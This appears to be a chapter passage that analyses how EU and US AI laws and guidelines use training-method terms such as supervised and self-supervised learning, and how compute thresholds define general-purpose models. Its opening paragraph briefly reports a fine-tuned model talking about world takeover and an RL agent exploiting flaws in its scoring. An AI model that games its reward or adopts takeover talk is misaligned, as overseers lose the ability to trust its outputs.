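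For an assistant after supervised fine-tuning, most of the risk lies in the examples and in how the model generalises from them. People can read the examples before training, but a reader who found only insecure code would hardly have expected the trained model to talk about taking over the world. People can also inspect the tasks and scoring used to train an agent by reinforcement learning, but the behaviour that earns the score emerges only during training. *Unsupervised learning and AI control* recommends thinking in detail about which behaviours would best satisfy the training objective. For such an agent, exploiting a flaw in the scoring can be one of them.

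## Laws that name the kind of training, 2021 to 2026

Several governments have defined the AI systems their laws cover partly by how developers train them. The words "supervised", "unsupervised" and "self-supervised" appear in legal definitions, lists of examples and official guidance. In most of these texts, these terms have little effect because other criteria determine which models the law covers.

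### The list in the EU's 2021 draft

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act. A brief from a university institute, Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), quotes the proposed definition of an AI system. It covered software that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals set by people, provided that its developers used at least one technique from a list. The list, in an annex by the European Commission, contained

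- machine learning, "including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning";
- approaches based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The list did not name self-supervised learning, though "including" left room for it. Adding statistical methods made the definition so broad that a spreadsheet applying Bayes' rule to the mailbox's counts to find P(spam|prize) could have counted as an AI system. Because the list contained both supervised and unsupervised learning, nobody needed to tell them apart to apply it.

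The final Act, in force since August 2024, has no such list. It defines an AI system by what it does, which is to infer from its input how to generate outputs. But it adds a category that the 2021 draft lacked, the general-purpose AI model, whose definition mentions training with self-supervision.

### What "including where" does

Article 3(63), in the text from the Council of the European Union, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems, "including where" the model is "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". Models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market are exempt.

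In the Article, "including where" introduces self-supervision as an example. "Where" alone would make it a requirement, and a developer could avoid the law by training a general model on labelled data. The current definition covers such a model and excludes narrow models, however much unlabelled data they learned from. *EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, also treats self-supervised models as one included group. The summary in *General-purpose AI models*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the category by its usefulness for various purposes and does not mention training.

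The Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but impose no duties, give self-supervision a larger role. Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. This is reasonable for language models, whose training text contains examples of many tasks. But the wording also covers a billion-parameter network that fills in hidden patches of microscope slides, which may be useful only for microscope slides.

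Recital 97 bases the definition of a general-purpose model on what the model can do. It lists "self-supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning" as typical training methods and leaves out supervised learning, although developers usually put chatbots through supervised fine-tuning. The omission has no legal effect, since the list begins with "such as". Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose models and doesn't mention how they are trained.

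### American definitions

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 put self-supervision closer to the centre of a definition. In the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), a "dual-use foundation model" is one that

- learned from broad data;
- "generally uses self-supervision";
- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- is applicable in a wide range of contexts;
- performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons.

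It is unclear whether "generally" makes self-supervision a requirement with exceptions or only describes most such models. The ambiguity hardly mattered in practice because the order's reporting duty didn't depend on how the training was classified. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences.

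President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another order that month directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). In June 2026 Trump signed an order on "covered frontier models". Agencies are to identify these models with classified tests of their ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks, regardless of the kind of training used.

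Two states have written their own definitions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law mentions reinforcement learning only to clarify that developers must include the operations used for it, and for fine-tuning, in their count.

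The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but required the computation to cost more than $100 million as well. It covered cheaper models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, if the computation for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. The act defined distillation as a supervised learning technique. That definition fits a small model that learns to predict text written by a larger one, although the loss is the same as in ordinary pretraining. Read literally, the definition leaves out a small model that writes its own answers and learns by reinforcement from the larger model's scores, so the name of the training method could have affected whether the law applied. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's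 law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

### The Commission's four kinds of learning

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) gives the most detailed official account of these terms. The Commission published them on 6 February 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, and the adopted text dates from 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

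Paragraph 32 lists supervised, unsupervised, self-supervised and reinforcement learning side by side. The next five paragraphs explain them:

| Kind of learning | The Commission's description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Learns from inputs paired with correct outputs | Spam filters, image classifiers, fraud detection |
| Unsupervised | Finds patterns in data without labels | Clustering, anomaly detection, generative models |
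| Self-supervised | Creates its own labels or objectives from unlabelled data | Autoencoders, adversarial networks, contrastive learning, language models |
| Reinforcement | Learns by trial and error from a reward | Robot arms, content recommendations |

The list has four entries, but paragraph 36 describes self-supervised learning as a "subcategory of unsupervised learning" that works "in a supervised fashion". The description is fair, though it conflicts with recital 97, which lists self-supervised and unsupervised learning as alternatives.

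The Commission's grouping of techniques is harder to defend. Its categories depend on where a model's targets come from, but "generative" describes which distribution the model learns. The Commission puts generative models in one paragraph and two examples of them, generative adversarial networks and language models that predict the next token, in another. One can reconcile the paragraphs by treating both examples as unsupervised models of the self-supervised kind. But an image generator that receives human labels is also generative, as is naive Bayes, which models P(x|y) from labelled emails, and neither is unsupervised by the Commission's own description.

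Adversarial networks are also an awkward example of self-supervision, because no part of an image serves as the target for another part. They fit the Commission's description only because it covers any objective made from the data.

None of this changes which systems the Act covers, because all four kinds of learning count as AI techniques. A company that mislabeled its language model as unsupervised or supervised would have the same duties.

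Under paragraph 42 of the guidelines, the definition of an AI system does not cover systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Under the same paragraph, long use may indicate that a system does only "basic data processing". Paragraph 49 excludes systems that perform no better than a basic statistical rule, such as always predicting the average share price.

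Yet the Commission's main example of supervised learning is a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled, and logistic regression is a standard way to build one. If paragraph 42 excludes only programs that speed up other calculations, the filter is an AI system. This reading fits the paragraph's examples, which include a fast approximation of part of a weather simulation. If the paragraph excludes regression itself, a filter trained on the same emails could be an AI system if it uses a neural network but ordinary software if it uses logistic regression. The guidelines do not settle which reading is correct, and say that each system needs its own assessment.

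### Counting operations instead

In July 2025 the European Commission explained how a developer can tell whether a model is general-purpose. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that Article 3(63) gives no specific criteria for this, and that a full list of the necessary abilities isn't feasible. The Commission instead set an indicative two-part test. The model's training must have used more than 10²³ operations, and the model must be able to generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

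The Commission chose computation because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, needed about 2.5 × 10²⁴. That is 25 times the threshold, but a quarter of the 10²⁵ operations above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

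The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect measure of generality. For a dataset of a given size, the amount of computation doesn't depend on whether the data is labelled or whether the text is varied or repetitive. The second part of the test partly makes up for this. The Commission holds that models that generate language have a wider range of abilities than models with any other kind of output, because they can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

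The Commission presents the test as building on recital 98, but the test uses only the recital's idea of size, not self-supervision. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to fill in missing parts of images is not general-purpose if that is all it can do, even though the Commission gives predicting missing pixels as its example of self-supervised learning in the other guidelines.

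The guidelines allow for cases where the test gives the wrong result. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose even if it passes. In exceptional cases, a model that fails can still be general-purpose because it is capable of a wide range of tasks.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, left all this in place. It changes the definition of a safety component and adds two definitions of company sizes, but does not change Article 3(63). It also adds a list of codes for the kinds of AI that an outside assessor may be qualified to check. Most of the machine-learning codes depend on the type of data, such as text or images. Only one depends on how a system learns, and it covers systems that "learn from their environment", which sounds like reinforcement learning.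 There are no codes for supervised or unsupervised learning.

### Four models under the EU definition

Suppose developers train each of the following models with 10²⁴ operations.

| Model | Passes the indicative test? | Range of tasks | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on varied web text | Yes | Wide | Very likely |
| Image classifier trained on labelled photographs | No | Narrow | No |
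| Chess program trained by reinforcement learning | No | Narrow | No |
| Language model trained mostly by reinforcement learning | Yes | Wide | Very likely |

The language model trained on web text is one of the Commission's examples of a general-purpose model. It would still be general-purpose if its developers replaced the web pages with a billion instructions and answers and called the training supervised.

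The Commission gives no example of an image classifier, but such a model falls outside the definition because it can only choose a category. Its human-labelled training data doesn't exclude it, since the definition doesn't require self-supervision. A classifier that wrote the category's name as text would still fall outside, because it would resemble the model that only transcribes speech. The case is harder if other developers reuse the classifier's internal features for medical scans, satellite images and factory inspections. Its developer could still cite the indicative test, but a regulator might argue that the model is one of the exceptions.

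If the classifier is part of a high-risk system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, Article 10 of the Act also requires the provider to manage how the training data are annotated and labelled. The data must be sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. These requirements concern who chose the targets and how well, which has more bearing on a system's behaviour than the name of the training method. The 2026 amendment delayed them until December 2027 for high-risk uses such as biometrics, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

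Whether a model trained mostly by reinforcement learning falls under the definition depends on what it learned to do. The Commission excludes a model that can only play chess or video games, even at 10²⁴ operations. A language model trained mostly by reinforcement learning can still write text and do many tasks, so it is included. It is unclear whether the definition covers a model that controls many kinds of robot in homes and factories but generates no language, images or video. Such a model fails the indicative test at any amount of computation, so a regulator would have to show that its range of physical tasks is wide enough to make it an exception.
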